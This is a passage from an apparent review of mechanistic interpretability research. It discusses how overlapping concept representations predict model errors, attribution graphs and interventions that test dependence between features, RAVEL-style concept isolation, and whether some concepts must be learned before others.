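| Two-step questions | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.699 | 0.603 |
| Facts in Dutch | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.419 | 0.219 |
| Facts in Korean | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.769 | 0.710 |
| Facts in Chinese | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.226 | 0.237 |

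Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN in 2018. It is an artificial language of commands, such as "jump twice", that a model has to turn into sequences of actions. Lu and colleagues trained small transformers with 8 to 64 dimensions on 4 to 80 percent of the distinct commands. The CI ranking beat the baseline in all 11 settings where the models made neither too few nor too many errors for a reliable test. In these settings, the correlation between a command's CI and whether the model got it right ranged from −0.04 to −0.28.

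SCAN's whole training set is known, which also allows checks that are hard to do with a large language model. In 11 of 13 settings, CI correlated more strongly with errors than the frequency of the concepts or of their pairings did. The trend generally held among commands with the same number of concepts, but it was weaker for commands with only two. Many of the failures on two-concept commands were mix-ups, such as jumping three times for "jump twice". CI compares only the concepts in the command, so it can't detect that "twice" is too close to "thrice".

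Lu and colleagues also tested whether a model's own CI ranking predicts its failures better than other models' rankings do. They trained 75 models on identical data, with different random starting points, and used each model's ranking to predict the failures of all the models. When the 75 rankings were ordered from the worst predictor of a model's failures (1) to the best (75), the model's own ranking came 42nd on average, compared with 38th by chance. The difference was statistically significant, but other models' rankings worked nearly as well. Most of what CI reflects therefore seems to come from the task and the training data, which the models share.

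For the two-step questions, Lu and colleagues used 26 datasets, mostly from Khandelwal and Pavlick, and kept only questions whose steps the model got right separately. The CI ranking beat the baseline in all three models. When they binned the Llama-3.2-3B questions by CI, the correlation between a bin's CI and its accuracy was −0.855.

The third setting treats recalling a fact in another language as a combination of the fact and the language. The fact's direction comes from the English prompt, such as "the capital of Spain is", and the language is represented by a set of perpendicular directions taken from ordinary text in that language, such as Spanish. The CI score is the sum of the fact's overlaps with those directions, divided by a number that is the same for every fact. In Llama-3.2-3B, ranking facts by this score beat the baseline in all ten languages tested. Across Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B,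 it did so in 19 of 20 cases, and the improvement was statistically significant in 18 of them.

The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model, which was trained on a lot of Chinese data, may retrieve some facts directly in Chinese instead of combining an English-centred fact with a language. If so, the angle between the fact and the language would not affect those answers.

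Existing data could be used to test the same reasoning on the two-step questions. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, Khandelwal and Pavlick could see the intermediate step when the task was translating opposites, but not when it was giving directors' birth years. CI should therefore predict failures on the first task but not on the second. Lu and colleagues pool such tasks. If CI predicted failures equally well on both, it would probably be measuring something other than interference between the steps.

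### What the correlation of −0.855 means

The correlation of −0.855 was calculated over bins of questions. For single questions in the same model, the correlation between CI and a correct answer was −0.210. Averaging over a bin removes most of the variation between questions, so a weak trend can produce a very strong correlation. Suppose we sort questions into ten equal bins by CI, and accuracy falls in steps of three percentage points, from 35 percent in the lowest bin to 8 percent in the highest. The correlation over bins is then −1, even though the correlation between a question's bin and whether the answer is right is only −0.21. A ranking like this is useful for choosing a difficult test set, but it only weakly predicts whether the model will get a particular question right.

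The result also depends on subtracting the cluster means. Without this step, the single-question correlation in Llama-3.2-3B changed from −0.210 to +0.178, and the ranking did slightly worse than the baseline. Lu and colleagues attribute the change to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Questions from different pairs of clusters had different typical CI values and accuracies, but within each pair, a higher CI still went with more errors. This is a good reason to subtract the means, but the researchers identified this model's clusters by looking at plots of the activations, and a different grouping might produce a different ranking. For the other models, they used an automatic clustering method, and the correlation remained negative.

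A random ranking is an easy baseline to beat. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 failed on 20 to 100 percent of combined questions, depending on the task. Ranking the hardest types of task first would therefore also do much better than chance, and Lu and colleagues don't compare CI with such a ranking. The controls for frequency and pairings cover only SCAN.

The evidence is weaker for whole categories of questions. Across categories of two-step questions, CI correlated with accuracy at −0.61 in Llama-3.2-3B, but the correlations in OLMo-7B (−0.36) and Qwen2.5-14B (−0.25) were not statistically significant. For held-out facts in other languages, the rank correlation was significant in only five of the ten languages. It was not significant in Japanese (−0.26), which Lu and colleagues present as a strong example.

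### Can a network recover overlapping features without loss?

Compressed sensing provides a serious theoretical objection to the idea that overlap causes errors. Its decoders can recover a few active features exactly despite their overlap, if the directions are suitably arranged. One such decoder picks the set of feature strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed activation. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) bases its definition of linear representation on this recovery result.

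Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, estimate that for a million concepts with 100 active at once, this kind of recovery needs about 920 dimensions. Reading each concept with a single dot product would need about 20,000. Many language models have around 4,000, which is enough for this kind of recovery but not for single dot products.

The next test was whether concepts could be recovered from new combinations. In the simplest version, a model learns from examples in which concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3 are active together, and the test pairs concept 1 with concept 3. A decoder that was given the true feature directions and searched for the best sparse solution identified the target concept with about 97 percent accuracy, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000. Linear probes did worse because they had learned shortcuts, such as using concept 2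 as a sign of concept 1. SAEs had no consistent advantage over the probes. The directions the SAEs learned were substantially wrong, and replacing their encoder with the better search did not fix this.

Overlap alone therefore doesn't make errors inevitable. But these experiments used artificial data, and the successful decoder was given the true directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried sparse search on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, using directions learned from data. Sparse search classified texts with 95.8 percent accuracy, compared with 95.6 percent for linear probes and 94.6 percent for SAEs. They did not hold out particular combinations of concepts, so the results don't show whether the method works on new combinations in a real model.

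Garg and colleagues make a version of this objection by extending their "cat" and "happy" example to any number of features. Their proof adds the same large vector to every feature's storage direction. Suppose each feature has its own direction of length 1, perpendicular to the others, and all the features share a component of length 2 that is perpendicular to those directions. Any two features then have a cosine of 0.8, but a network can still read them without cross-talk by ignoring the shared component. This may also explain why raw cosines predicted so badly in Llama-3.2-3B. Subtracting a cluster's mean removes the part its members share, and much of that part may be harmless.

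Lu and colleagues accept these results but argue that decoding in real models is lossy. Exact recovery assumes no noise and an ideal decoder, and training may not produce either. With noise, the guarantees get weaker as the relevant features overlap more. The researchers also prove a limit for a network that reads features with dot products. If each reading vector differs from the ideal one by at most η, the error in any feature is at most

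ε + ηk‖A‖,

where ε is the error with ideal reading vectors, k is the number of active features, and ‖A‖ measures how far their directions line up. For two directions of length 1 with cosine c, ‖A‖ is √(1 + |c|), which is 1 if they are perpendicular and 1.26 if their cosine is 0.6. Overlap therefore raises the limit on the damage that imperfect reading can do. It doesn't follow that the actual damage increases, and Lu and colleagues did not measure how imperfect the reading is in any of their models.

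The failures of linear probes on new combinations make the reply more plausible, since a layer of a network also starts by taking dot products. To test the reply, researchers could take high-CI combinations that a model gets wrong and try to recover both concepts from the activations with the best decoder available. If the decoder succeeds, the information was present and the model failed to use it, but if even a very good decoder fails, the information may already have been lost.

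*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) also gives a theoretical argument for perpendicular directions. It considers linear classifiers trained on only some combinations of concepts. The classifiers must correctly classify every other combination and give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of examples they were trained on. The paper proves that, under standard training, this is possible only if the representation is a sum of one part per concept and the directions for different concepts are perpendicular. Several image models, including CLIP, had this structure to some degree, and having more of it correlated with better accuracy on unseen combinations.

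This is consistent with compressed sensing because the assumptions differ. Uselis and colleagues allow only linear classifiers and require every combination of concept values to work, while compressed sensing allows a search and assumes that nearly all concepts are absent. The disagreement about language models is therefore partly empirical, and depends on how the later layers read features and how many features are active at once.

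Even in Lu and colleagues' data, more overlap did not always mean more errors. In OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy did not rise steadily within the top tenth or so of the ranking, where CI is highest. Lu and colleagues suggest that some of these concepts may overlap constructively, like the correlated words that Prieto and colleagues studied. CI can't distinguish this from harmful overlap.

### Other predictors and a test of cause

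*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) proposes a different predictor, called homomorphism error. It measures how far off a small auxiliary function is when it predicts a model's representation of a phrase such as "jump twice" from the model's representations of the parts. A low error means the model represents the phrase as a regular combination of its parts.

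Researchers trained small transformers on commands like those in SCAN and inserted up to 15 meaningless words into the training examples. As they added more of these words, the homomorphism error for words like "twice" rose, and accuracy on longer commands fell from about 47 to 42 percent. A curve fitted to the results explained 73 percent of the variation in average accuracy.

That figure can't be compared directly with CI's correlations, because An and Du predicted models' average performance after training with different amounts of noise, while Lu and colleagues predicted which combinations a given model gets wrong. Homomorphism error also requires the model's representations of combined phrases, so it is less useful for choosing combinations that nobody has run yet. Nobody has reported testing both measures on the same models and combinations.

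An and Du also intervened by adding a penalty on homomorphism error during training, which reduced the error and improved accuracy on the longer commands (p = 0.023). Why accuracy improved is less clear. For the penalty, they defined the representation of the whole phrase as the average of its two words' representations, and they gave both of those to the auxiliary function. The function could therefore reach zero error just by averaging its inputs, whether or not the model combines the words' meanings in a regular way.

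Lu and colleagues did not change any angles, so their results can't show whether overlap causes errors. Poor learning might cause both, for example. SCAN would be a good place to test this, since the models are small and the training data are known. Researchers could train many models on the same commands, penalising the overlap between a different random set of concept pairs in each. If overlap causes errors, a model should fail less often on commands that contain a penalised pair than models in which that pair was left alone. On commands without a penalised pair, the failure rates should not differ. Pushing other pairs closer together should increase failures on commands that contain them. The researchers would also have to check that the models handle each concept equally well on its own, because otherwise the penalty might have improved the individual concepts rather than their combination.

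In a trained model, researchers could rotate the activation for one concept away from the activation for another while the model runs, and see whether wrong answers become right. Any rotation may produce activations that later layers can't process properly, so researchers should compare the results with those from a rotation of the same size that leaves the overlap between the two concepts unchanged.

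The closest existing evidence is the experiment by Miller and colleagues, in which reducing the overlap between features did not significantly change a model's accuracy. This is some evidence against the idea that overlap greatly reduces accuracy in general. But they did not look separately at problems whose concepts had overlapped, where Lu and colleagues would expect an improvement.

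## Does one concept depend on another while the model is running?

In Khandelwal and Pavlick's translation task, the English word "authentic" appeared in a model's activations before the Spanish "auténtico". The model might have produced the Spanish word without using the English one, so this order doesn't prove that the second depended on the first. To find out, researchers have to change the earlier concept inside the model and see what happens to the later one.

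### Three forms of dependence

Two features, A and B, can appear to depend on each other for three reasons:

- A helps compute B (A → B → output). For example, "Dallas" activates "Texas", which leads the model to "Austin".
- A gates B (B → output, with A controlling the arrow). "Texas" might be active in any case but lead to "Austin" only if the prompt asks for a capital.
- A and B share a cause (C → A and C → B, with no arrow between A and B). The word "Paris" might activate one feature for France and another for fashion, neither of which needs the other.

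Two interventions separate these cases.

| | Remove A. Does B weaken? | Hold B fixed and remove A. Does B's effect on the output change? |
|---|---|---|
| A helps compute B | Yes | No |
| A gates B | No | Yes |
| A and B share a cause | No | No |

If both answers are yes, A helps compute B and also gates it. Correlations between activations can't distinguish these cases, since features with a shared cause also rise and fall together. To test for gating, researchers use the four-cell test but set B's value themselves, so that removing A can't change the result by weakening B.

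Removing A to test whether B depends on it can mislead whether or not B weakens. B may stay active because a backup has taken over, as in self-repair. The reading of B may also drop only because B's direction overlaps with the A direction being subtracted.

### How researchers build a dependence graph

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, has about 235 active features per word under the method Anthropic uses to study it. A ten-word prompt therefore has over 2,000 active features, which form more than two million pairs. Testing every pair would take too long, so researchers estimate the effects, draw the strongest as arrows in a graph, and check a few by intervening on the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version, called an attribution graph.

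They begin by replacing part of the model with features. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes the information at each position. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its features can replace the MLP's computation. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When they replaced every MLP in a small 18-layer model this way, the most likely next word stayed the same on half of the test prompts.

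For any single prompt, they close the remaining gap by adding error terms, which contain whatever the features don't capture. They also hold the attention patterns (how much each position draws from the others) and the rescaling of activations fixed at their values from the original run. The replacement then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and each feature has a linear effect on the input to later features.

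The strength of an arrow from feature s to feature t is

a_s × w_st,

where a_s is the activation of s and w_st is the weight of all the direct paths from s to t. The arrows into a feature add up to its input. Suppose that "Texas" receives 1.2 from "Dallas" (an activation of 4 times a weight of 0.3) and 0.3 from everything else, and that it becomes active when its input exceeds 1. The total is 1.5, so "Texas" is active. Without "Dallas" the input is 0.3, and "Texas" switches off completely.

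Researchers can build similar graphs, often called feature circuits, from SAEs at successive layers. They estimate each arrow with a derivative, which measures how quickly the later feature's score changes as the earlier feature gets stronger.

The next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every arrow and scale the arrows into each feature so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its arrows, and one feature's influence on another is the sum over all paths between them. If M is the matrix of scaled arrows, the influences are

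M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I.

If "Dallas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 0.4 of the input to "Austin", that path adds 0.2 to the influence of "Dallas" on "Austin". Because the method ignores signs, a feature that suppresses the answer can rank as high as one that promotes it. Keeping only the most influential features typically leaves a tenth of them and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20 percent.

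Finally, the researchers checked the graph by ablating features in the original model. Across pairs of features, the influence of the earlier feature on the later one in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect measured when the earlier feature was removed. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the replacement model and the original pointed in similar directions (a cosine of about 0.8), but the differences grew over later layers, so long chains of arrows are less reliable than short ones.

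Freezing attention also hides a common kind of gating. A concept can matter because it determines which positions an attention head attends to, and so whether other information reaches the position where the model uses it. In one example, the 18-layer model had to complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N. The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects attention. Their interventions also freeze attention, so they can't reveal the missing dependence.

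Each arrow describes one prompt. For a more general picture, researchers can use the virtual weight V between two features, which measures how well the direction that one writes matches the direction that the other reads. But many large virtual weights are accidental, like the connections that Olah and colleagues studied, and some link features that are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that makes the model name a game, many had no clear link to games. They got a more sensible list by ranking connections by

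V × (average of a_s a_t) / (average of a_t),

which takes into account how strongly the two features are active together. Costa and Tolooshams's effective interference uses co-activation for the same reason. The correction has a cost, since some pairs with tiny weights now rank high because they are so often active together. Features with a shared cause are often active together too.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

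Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have found Texas first and then its capital, or memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin.

The researchers grouped features with similar meanings. In the graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "capital" activates a group that makes the model name a capital. Both lead to features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contains a route that bypasses "Texas", so the model seems to reason in two steps and use a memorised association at the same time.

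They then suppressed each group in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "Austin" but hardly affected the "say a capital" group, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

In the most persuasive test, the researchers replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and identified the features for California. They then ran the original Dallas prompt, suppressing the "Texas" features and activating the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, but the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly.

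These results are good evidence that "Dallas" helps compute "Texas" and that "Texas" affects the answer. They don't establish how much the shortcut contributes, because a strong enough push toward California can override it. The researchers also set features to a negative multiple of their normal value, a stronger intervention than removing them. Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because up to the last layer of an intervention, the method allows only the direct effects that the graph already contains. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

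The experiment also leaves open whether "capital" gates "Texas". The two might contribute separately to "Austin", or "Texas" might have no effect unless the prompt asks for a capital. Suppressing one group of features at a time gives the same pattern in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure the input to the "Austin" features with both groups active, with each suppressed alone, and with both suppressed.

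In the 18-layer model, the graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" had two parallel routes. Ablating either the "Michael Jordan" group or the "sport" group greatly reduced the score for "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other group. The answer depends on both concepts, although neither depends much on the other.

Some answers require an intermediate concept because a single feature can't compute them directly from the inputs. Ameisen and colleagues show this for addition. A feature becomes active when its total input passes a threshold. Suppose one feature reads two numbers directly and is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The problems 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four numbers, so the feature's total input over each pair of problems is the same. If it passes the threshold for both problems in the first pair, it must pass it for at least one in the second,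 even though neither of those sums is 5. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses intermediate features such as "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". These determine the last digit, while a separate route estimates the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98 and left the size estimate mostly intact.

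A dependence can also be confined to one position in the text. When the model had to write a second line that rhymed with "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of that line. Steering these features changed the line's final word only when the steering was applied at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

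All these examples are successes that the researchers chose to present. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Several groups have since built their own versions of the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

### When an intervention changes which features are active

An arrow estimated from a derivative describes features that were active before the intervention, which is a problem if the intervention changes which features are active. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured how often this happens in TopK SAEs, which give every feature a score, keep the k highest and set the rest to zero. In five public pairs of SAEs at neighbouring layers, removing one feature changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases.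 Weakening a feature by a tenth changed the selection in 19 to 25 percent.

Suppose k is 2 and the scores at the next layer are 5.0 for "state", 3.0 for "Texas" and 2.9 for "Oklahoma". Removing an earlier feature lowers the "Texas" score to 2.8.

| Feature | Before | Predicted with a fixed selection | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| "state" | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| "Texas" | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| "Oklahoma" | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |

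One score changed by 0.2, but two features changed by about 3. A graph that assumes a fixed selection predicts a slight weakening of "Texas" and misses "Oklahoma". In Li's measurements, when the selection changed, features that entered or left it accounted for 73 to 84 percent of the squared change on average. The fixed-selection graph's median error was 74 to 80 percent of the size of the true change, only a little better than predicting no change.

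Li's remedy, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every score and then selects the top k again. This cut the median error to between 3 and 13 percent. In one of the pairs, the advantage disappeared when Li removed all 16 active features at once. Rerunning the model gives the exact answer and was faster on a data-centre chip. It took 2.9 milliseconds for 48 interventions, compared with 10.3 for the margin graph.

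The margin graph predicted the features better than the fixed selection did, but it predicted the model's behaviour worse. Li put the predicted features back into the model and measured its preference for the verb form that agreed with the subject. The average error was 0.285 with the margin graph, 0.146 with the fixed selection and 0.237 when predicting no change. The features that enter and leave add up to a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the model's activation. The part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct shifts the other way and cancels the excess. Much of the apparent change is therefore in how the SAE describes the activation rather than in the activation itself.

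This also weakens the simplest test for whether A helps compute B, which is to remove A and check whether B is still active. In a TopK SAE, B may become inactive because another feature's score rose above B's, even if B's own score didn't change. Researchers should instead compare B's score before selection, with and without A.

The finding doesn't apply equally to every graph. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, where features don't compete for places, removing one feature pushed others across zero in 69 percent of cases, but those features accounted for only 5 percent of the change. The fixed-selection graph's error was just 7.5 percent. Features in Anthropic's transcoders don't compete for places either, but each has its own threshold, and its activation jumps when it crosses that threshold. Li didn't measure SAEs of this kind. The models Li tested also had only 70 million or 160 million parameters.

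Long chains were also a problem. When Li predicted the features two layers ahead through the SAE features in between, the error was 88 percent with a fixed selection and almost 100 percent with the margin graph. Following the activation itself through both layers gave an error of 5 percent, because this kept the part of the activation that the middle SAE couldn't reconstruct.

### Changing a city's country but not its language

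Another way to study dependence is to try to change one concept without changing related ones. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark for this. It covers five kinds of entity, including 3,552 cities, each with a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

To test a candidate representation of "country", researchers run the model on a prompt about Paris and another about Tokyo. They copy the candidate part of Tokyo's activation into Paris's and keep the rest:

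h_new = h_Paris + Rᵀ(R h_Tokyo − R h_Paris),

where the rows of R are the directions that are supposed to represent the country. If Paris is (1, 3), Tokyo is (5, 2), and the first number represents the country, the new activation is (5, 3). The model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

The Cause score is the percentage of swaps that change the intended attribute to the new value. The Iso (isolation) score is the percentage that leave another attribute unchanged. The final score is the average of the two. An intervention that does nothing has a Cause score of about 0 and an Iso score of about 100, so its final score is about 50, which is the baseline for judging any other score.

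On Llama 2-7B, a 2023 model, replacing the whole activation scored about 40 and replacing SAE features scored 47 to 49, both lower than leaving the activation unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions by training on the answers that a successful swap should produce, scored about 57. A multi-task version of DAS that also trains on the attributes that should stay the same scored highest, with 60.1 on new entities and 65.6 on new prompts.

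In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) later trained a second network to choose both the directions and the words at which to intervene. On Llama 3-8B, the method averaged 84.7 over the five kinds of entity, compared with 76.0 for multi-task DAS. The table shows the results for cities.

| Method | Cause | Iso | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention (approximate) | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Multi-task DAS | 55.8 | 77.9 | 66.9 |
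| HyperDAS | 70.8 | 93.9 | 82.4 |
| HyperDAS, symmetric | 76.9 | 90.9 | 83.9 |
| HyperDAS, symmetric, trained on all entity types | 16.8 | 94.7 | 55.8 |

The last row shows why the average alone can mislead, since this version hardly changed anything.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a method this powerful might create a new way to control the answer instead of finding the one the model uses. The standard version usually read from the last part of a city's name in one prompt but wrote to the second-last part in the other. If it had located the concept, it should have read and written in the same place. The symmetric version, which treats the two prompts alike, did slightly better on cities, but it averaged 76.9 over all five kinds of entity, hardly more than multi-task DAS. Much of the standard version's overall gain therefore depends on treating the prompts differently, which is hard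 to justify as a description of the model.

Newer methods don't always beat DAS. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), a new method trained with the study's usual objective scored below DAS and the other trained methods on RAVEL. These scores aren't comparable with those above, because the study used the protocol of *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods. SAEs trained to have cleaner features haven't clearly improved isolation either. *C²R* (2026) reduced two known faults of SAEs, including feature absorption, but its RAVEL scores were about the same as those of ordinary SAEs.

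A poor isolation score may reflect the model as well as the method. Huang and colleagues found that country and language were hard to separate, as were latitude and longitude, while language and continent could be separated. The same pairs were difficult for all five supervised methods they tested, so the difficulty probably lies in the model. A model might work out a city's language from its country, in which case changing the country should also change the language. A method could then get a perfect isolation score only by breaking a real dependence between the two.

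If the model computes language from country, changing the country should change the language, but not the other way round. The directions DAS found for each attribute also changed the other, so country and language may share a representation. But DAS searches for any direction that changes the language, so it may have found directions that represent the country. To settle this, researchers could look for directions that change the language but not the country, in a layer after the model has computed the country.

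Whether two attributes seem separable depends on the layer, and two that seem inseparable early in a model may be separate by the middle. In Llama 2-7B, the isolation score for "country" rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Sun and colleagues got their best results around layer 15 of Llama 3-8B, and *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) chose layer 14 of Llama 3.1-8B to isolate a city's language.

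Editing one fact in a model can alter others. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) predicts these ripple effects from how entangled the facts' representations are. It links the capital of France to 258 other facts and the official language of Italy to 250.

A dependence found in one context may not hold in another. Hoang and colleagues' procedure for swapping a city's country in Gemma-2-2B selected between 2,828 and 12,900 of an SAE's 65,536 features, depending on the type of SAE. For tasks such as copying a word or applying a rule from the prompt, it selected 4 to 78 features, none of which were among those for countries. Removing a single feature from this smaller set had widely scattered effects on the output, so the effect of such a feature on a particular answer depends as much on the prompt as on the feature.

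### Animals and dogs

Some concepts depend on each other by definition. Every dog is an animal, so a model that represents something as a dog should also represent it as an animal. Kiho Park and colleagues derived a geometric prediction from such hierarchies in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024). Adding the vector for "animal" should make all animal words more likely without favouring dogs over cats. The part of "dog" that distinguishes dogs from other animals should therefore be perpendicular to "animal":

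v_animal · (v_dog − v_animal) = 0.

For example, if "animal" is (2, 0), "dog" is (2, 1) and "cat" is (2, −1), then the difference between "dog" and "animal" is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to "animal". But "dog" and "animal" have a cosine of 0.89. Concepts in a hierarchy should therefore overlap heavily, and the right angle should appear only after subtracting the parent from the child. By the same reasoning, the difference between "animal" and "plant" should be perpendicular to the difference between "dog" and "cat".

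Park and colleagues tested this on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in hierarchies. They took the vectors that Gemma and Llama 3 use to score possible next words, and rescaled the space before measuring angles. The results broadly matched the predictions.

Some of these right angles are stronger evidence of a hierarchy than others. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated differences are nearly perpendicular, so the difference between "animal" and "plant" could be perpendicular to the difference between "dog" and "cat" without a hierarchy. A right angle between "animal" and the difference "dog" minus "animal" is less likely to arise by chance. If "animal" and "dog" were unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine would be about −0.71, not 0. But if researchers estimate "animal" from a list of words that includes dogs, they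 build some of the expected overlap into the vector. A useful control is to apply the same procedure to made-up categories of random words.

The geometry also doesn't show which concept the model computes first. The model may compute "dog" and derive "animal" from it, or compute "animal" and then narrow it to "dog". Researchers could remove "animal" at an early layer and check whether "dog" still becomes active later, then do the reverse. SAE features complicate this test because an "animal" feature may stay inactive on dogs if the "dog" feature already includes the animal information, a problem called feature absorption.

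### Classifiers built from named concepts

Developers of some image classifiers specify the concepts in advance. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts such as "grey wings" and "grey tail", then uses only these predictions to classify the bird. A concept embedding model does the same but represents each concept with a vector. Many such models predict each concept separately, although real birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails.

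In *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) tested whether the learned representations reflect such relations. In their simplest dataset, each handwritten digit always had the same colour, so the vector for a digit should be closest to the vector for its colour. In concept embedding models, 13 percent of concepts failed this test on average. Vectors found by separating an ordinary classifier's activations for images with a concept from those for images without it passed every time. But on photographs of birds and on simple shapes, both methods found different relations when the researchers retrained the model from another random starting point.

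The relations in this study are correlations. The digit 2 and its colour occurred together only because the dataset's designers paired them, so this is a case of shared cause. A classifier could represent the pairing perfectly without using either concept to compute the other.

Correlations are still useful when a person corrects the classifier. Raman and colleagues wrote an algorithm that fills in the concepts an expert is unsure of from those the expert has confirmed, which made the corrections more effective. Later in 2024, Moritz Vandenhirtz and colleagues built this idea into the classifier. Their stochastic concept bottleneck models learn how concepts vary together, so correcting one prediction updates the others. Gabriele Dominici and colleagues went further with causal concept graph models, which compute some concepts from others by following the arrows of an explicit graph.

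The two designs should respond differently to an intervention. If an expert reports that a bird has grey wings, a grey tail becomes more likely, and a classifier that has learned this correlation should update its prediction. If someone digitally recolours the wings in the photograph, the tail doesn't change, so the classifier should not make the same update. A causal graph can handle both cases, but only if its arrows correctly represent what causes what.

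## Must some concepts be learned before others?

Suppose a language model learns to turn "child" into "children" (concept A, plurals) and also into "CHILDREN" (concept B, plurals in capital letters). Three different claims might be true of these concepts:

- Order: the model learns A earlier than B.
- Help: learning A reduces the training that the model needs to learn B.
- Necessity: the model can't learn B without A.

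Developers often save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. Researchers can find out which of two tasks the model learns first by testing both on each checkpoint. To find out whether learning one task helps the model learn the other, or is necessary for it, they have to change the training. For example, they could remove ordinary plurals from the data and see whether the model takes longer to learn capitalised plurals or never learns them.

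Order is weak evidence for the other two claims, since A may be learned first only because it is easier or more common in the data. Necessity is the hardest to establish. If B hasn't appeared after a million training steps without A, it might still appear after two million. An experiment can therefore show only that B needs A within a given amount of training, unless there is also a proof that the remaining data do not determine B. None of the three claims implies that B depends on A at run time.

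### Prerequisites as a saving in data

An early definition of a prerequisite for language models is based on whether learning one skill helps a model learn another. In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) draw an arrow from skill A to skill B if a model needs no more data in total to learn B from an equal mixture of A and B examples than from B examples alone. They count B as learned when the model's error on new B examples falls to a set level.

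This test is demanding because only half of the mixture consists of B examples. Suppose a model needs 1,000 B examples to learn B when trained on them alone, but only 700 when also trained on 700 A examples. A helps, but the mixture takes 1,400 examples in total, so there is no arrow. An arrow means that, on average, A examples are at least as useful for learning B as the B examples they replace.

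A model can learn some skills faster when it also trains on simpler ones. In one task, a small language model had to follow chains of true-or-false variables, such as "r is true, y is not r, b is not y". When only a third of its training examples were about the third variable and the rest were about the first or second, the model learned to find the third in 35.9 percent fewer steps than when all the examples were about the third. It therefore needed about a fifth as many examples of the third variable.

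An arrow from A to B doesn't mean that A must be learned first, or even that B logically depends on A. The same model needed 32 percent fewer training steps to learn the ones digit of a sum when half of its examples asked for the tens digit instead, even though the ones digit can be worked out without the tens digit. Perhaps the tens-digit examples gave the model more varied practice at reading the numbers.

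The arrows also depend on how researchers divide the data into skills. Chen and colleagues found 97.4 percent of all possible arrows in a dataset divided by type of instruction, but 3.9 percent in legal texts divided by source. Testing every pair takes too long when there are many skills, so they also used a faster test, in which they trained a model briefly on A and drew an arrow if its error on B fell. This test omits the comparison between A's examples and B's own, so it can count general practice as a prerequisite.

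The method was still useful for choosing training data. A model with 3 billion parameters scored higher after further training on 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a mixture based on the arrows than after further training on 3 billion drawn equally from every source. This result supports the method as a whole but isn't evidence for any particular arrow.

### Combinations usually appear after their parts

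*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) is an influential early study of the order in which models learn concepts. The researchers trained small diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, to draw circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training set contained large red circles and shapes that differed from these in one property. The researchers then asked for the missing combinations. Around the 20th pass through the data, the models learned to draw blue in combinations one property away from a training example. They learned to draw the small blue triangle, which was two properties away, only around the 40th pass.

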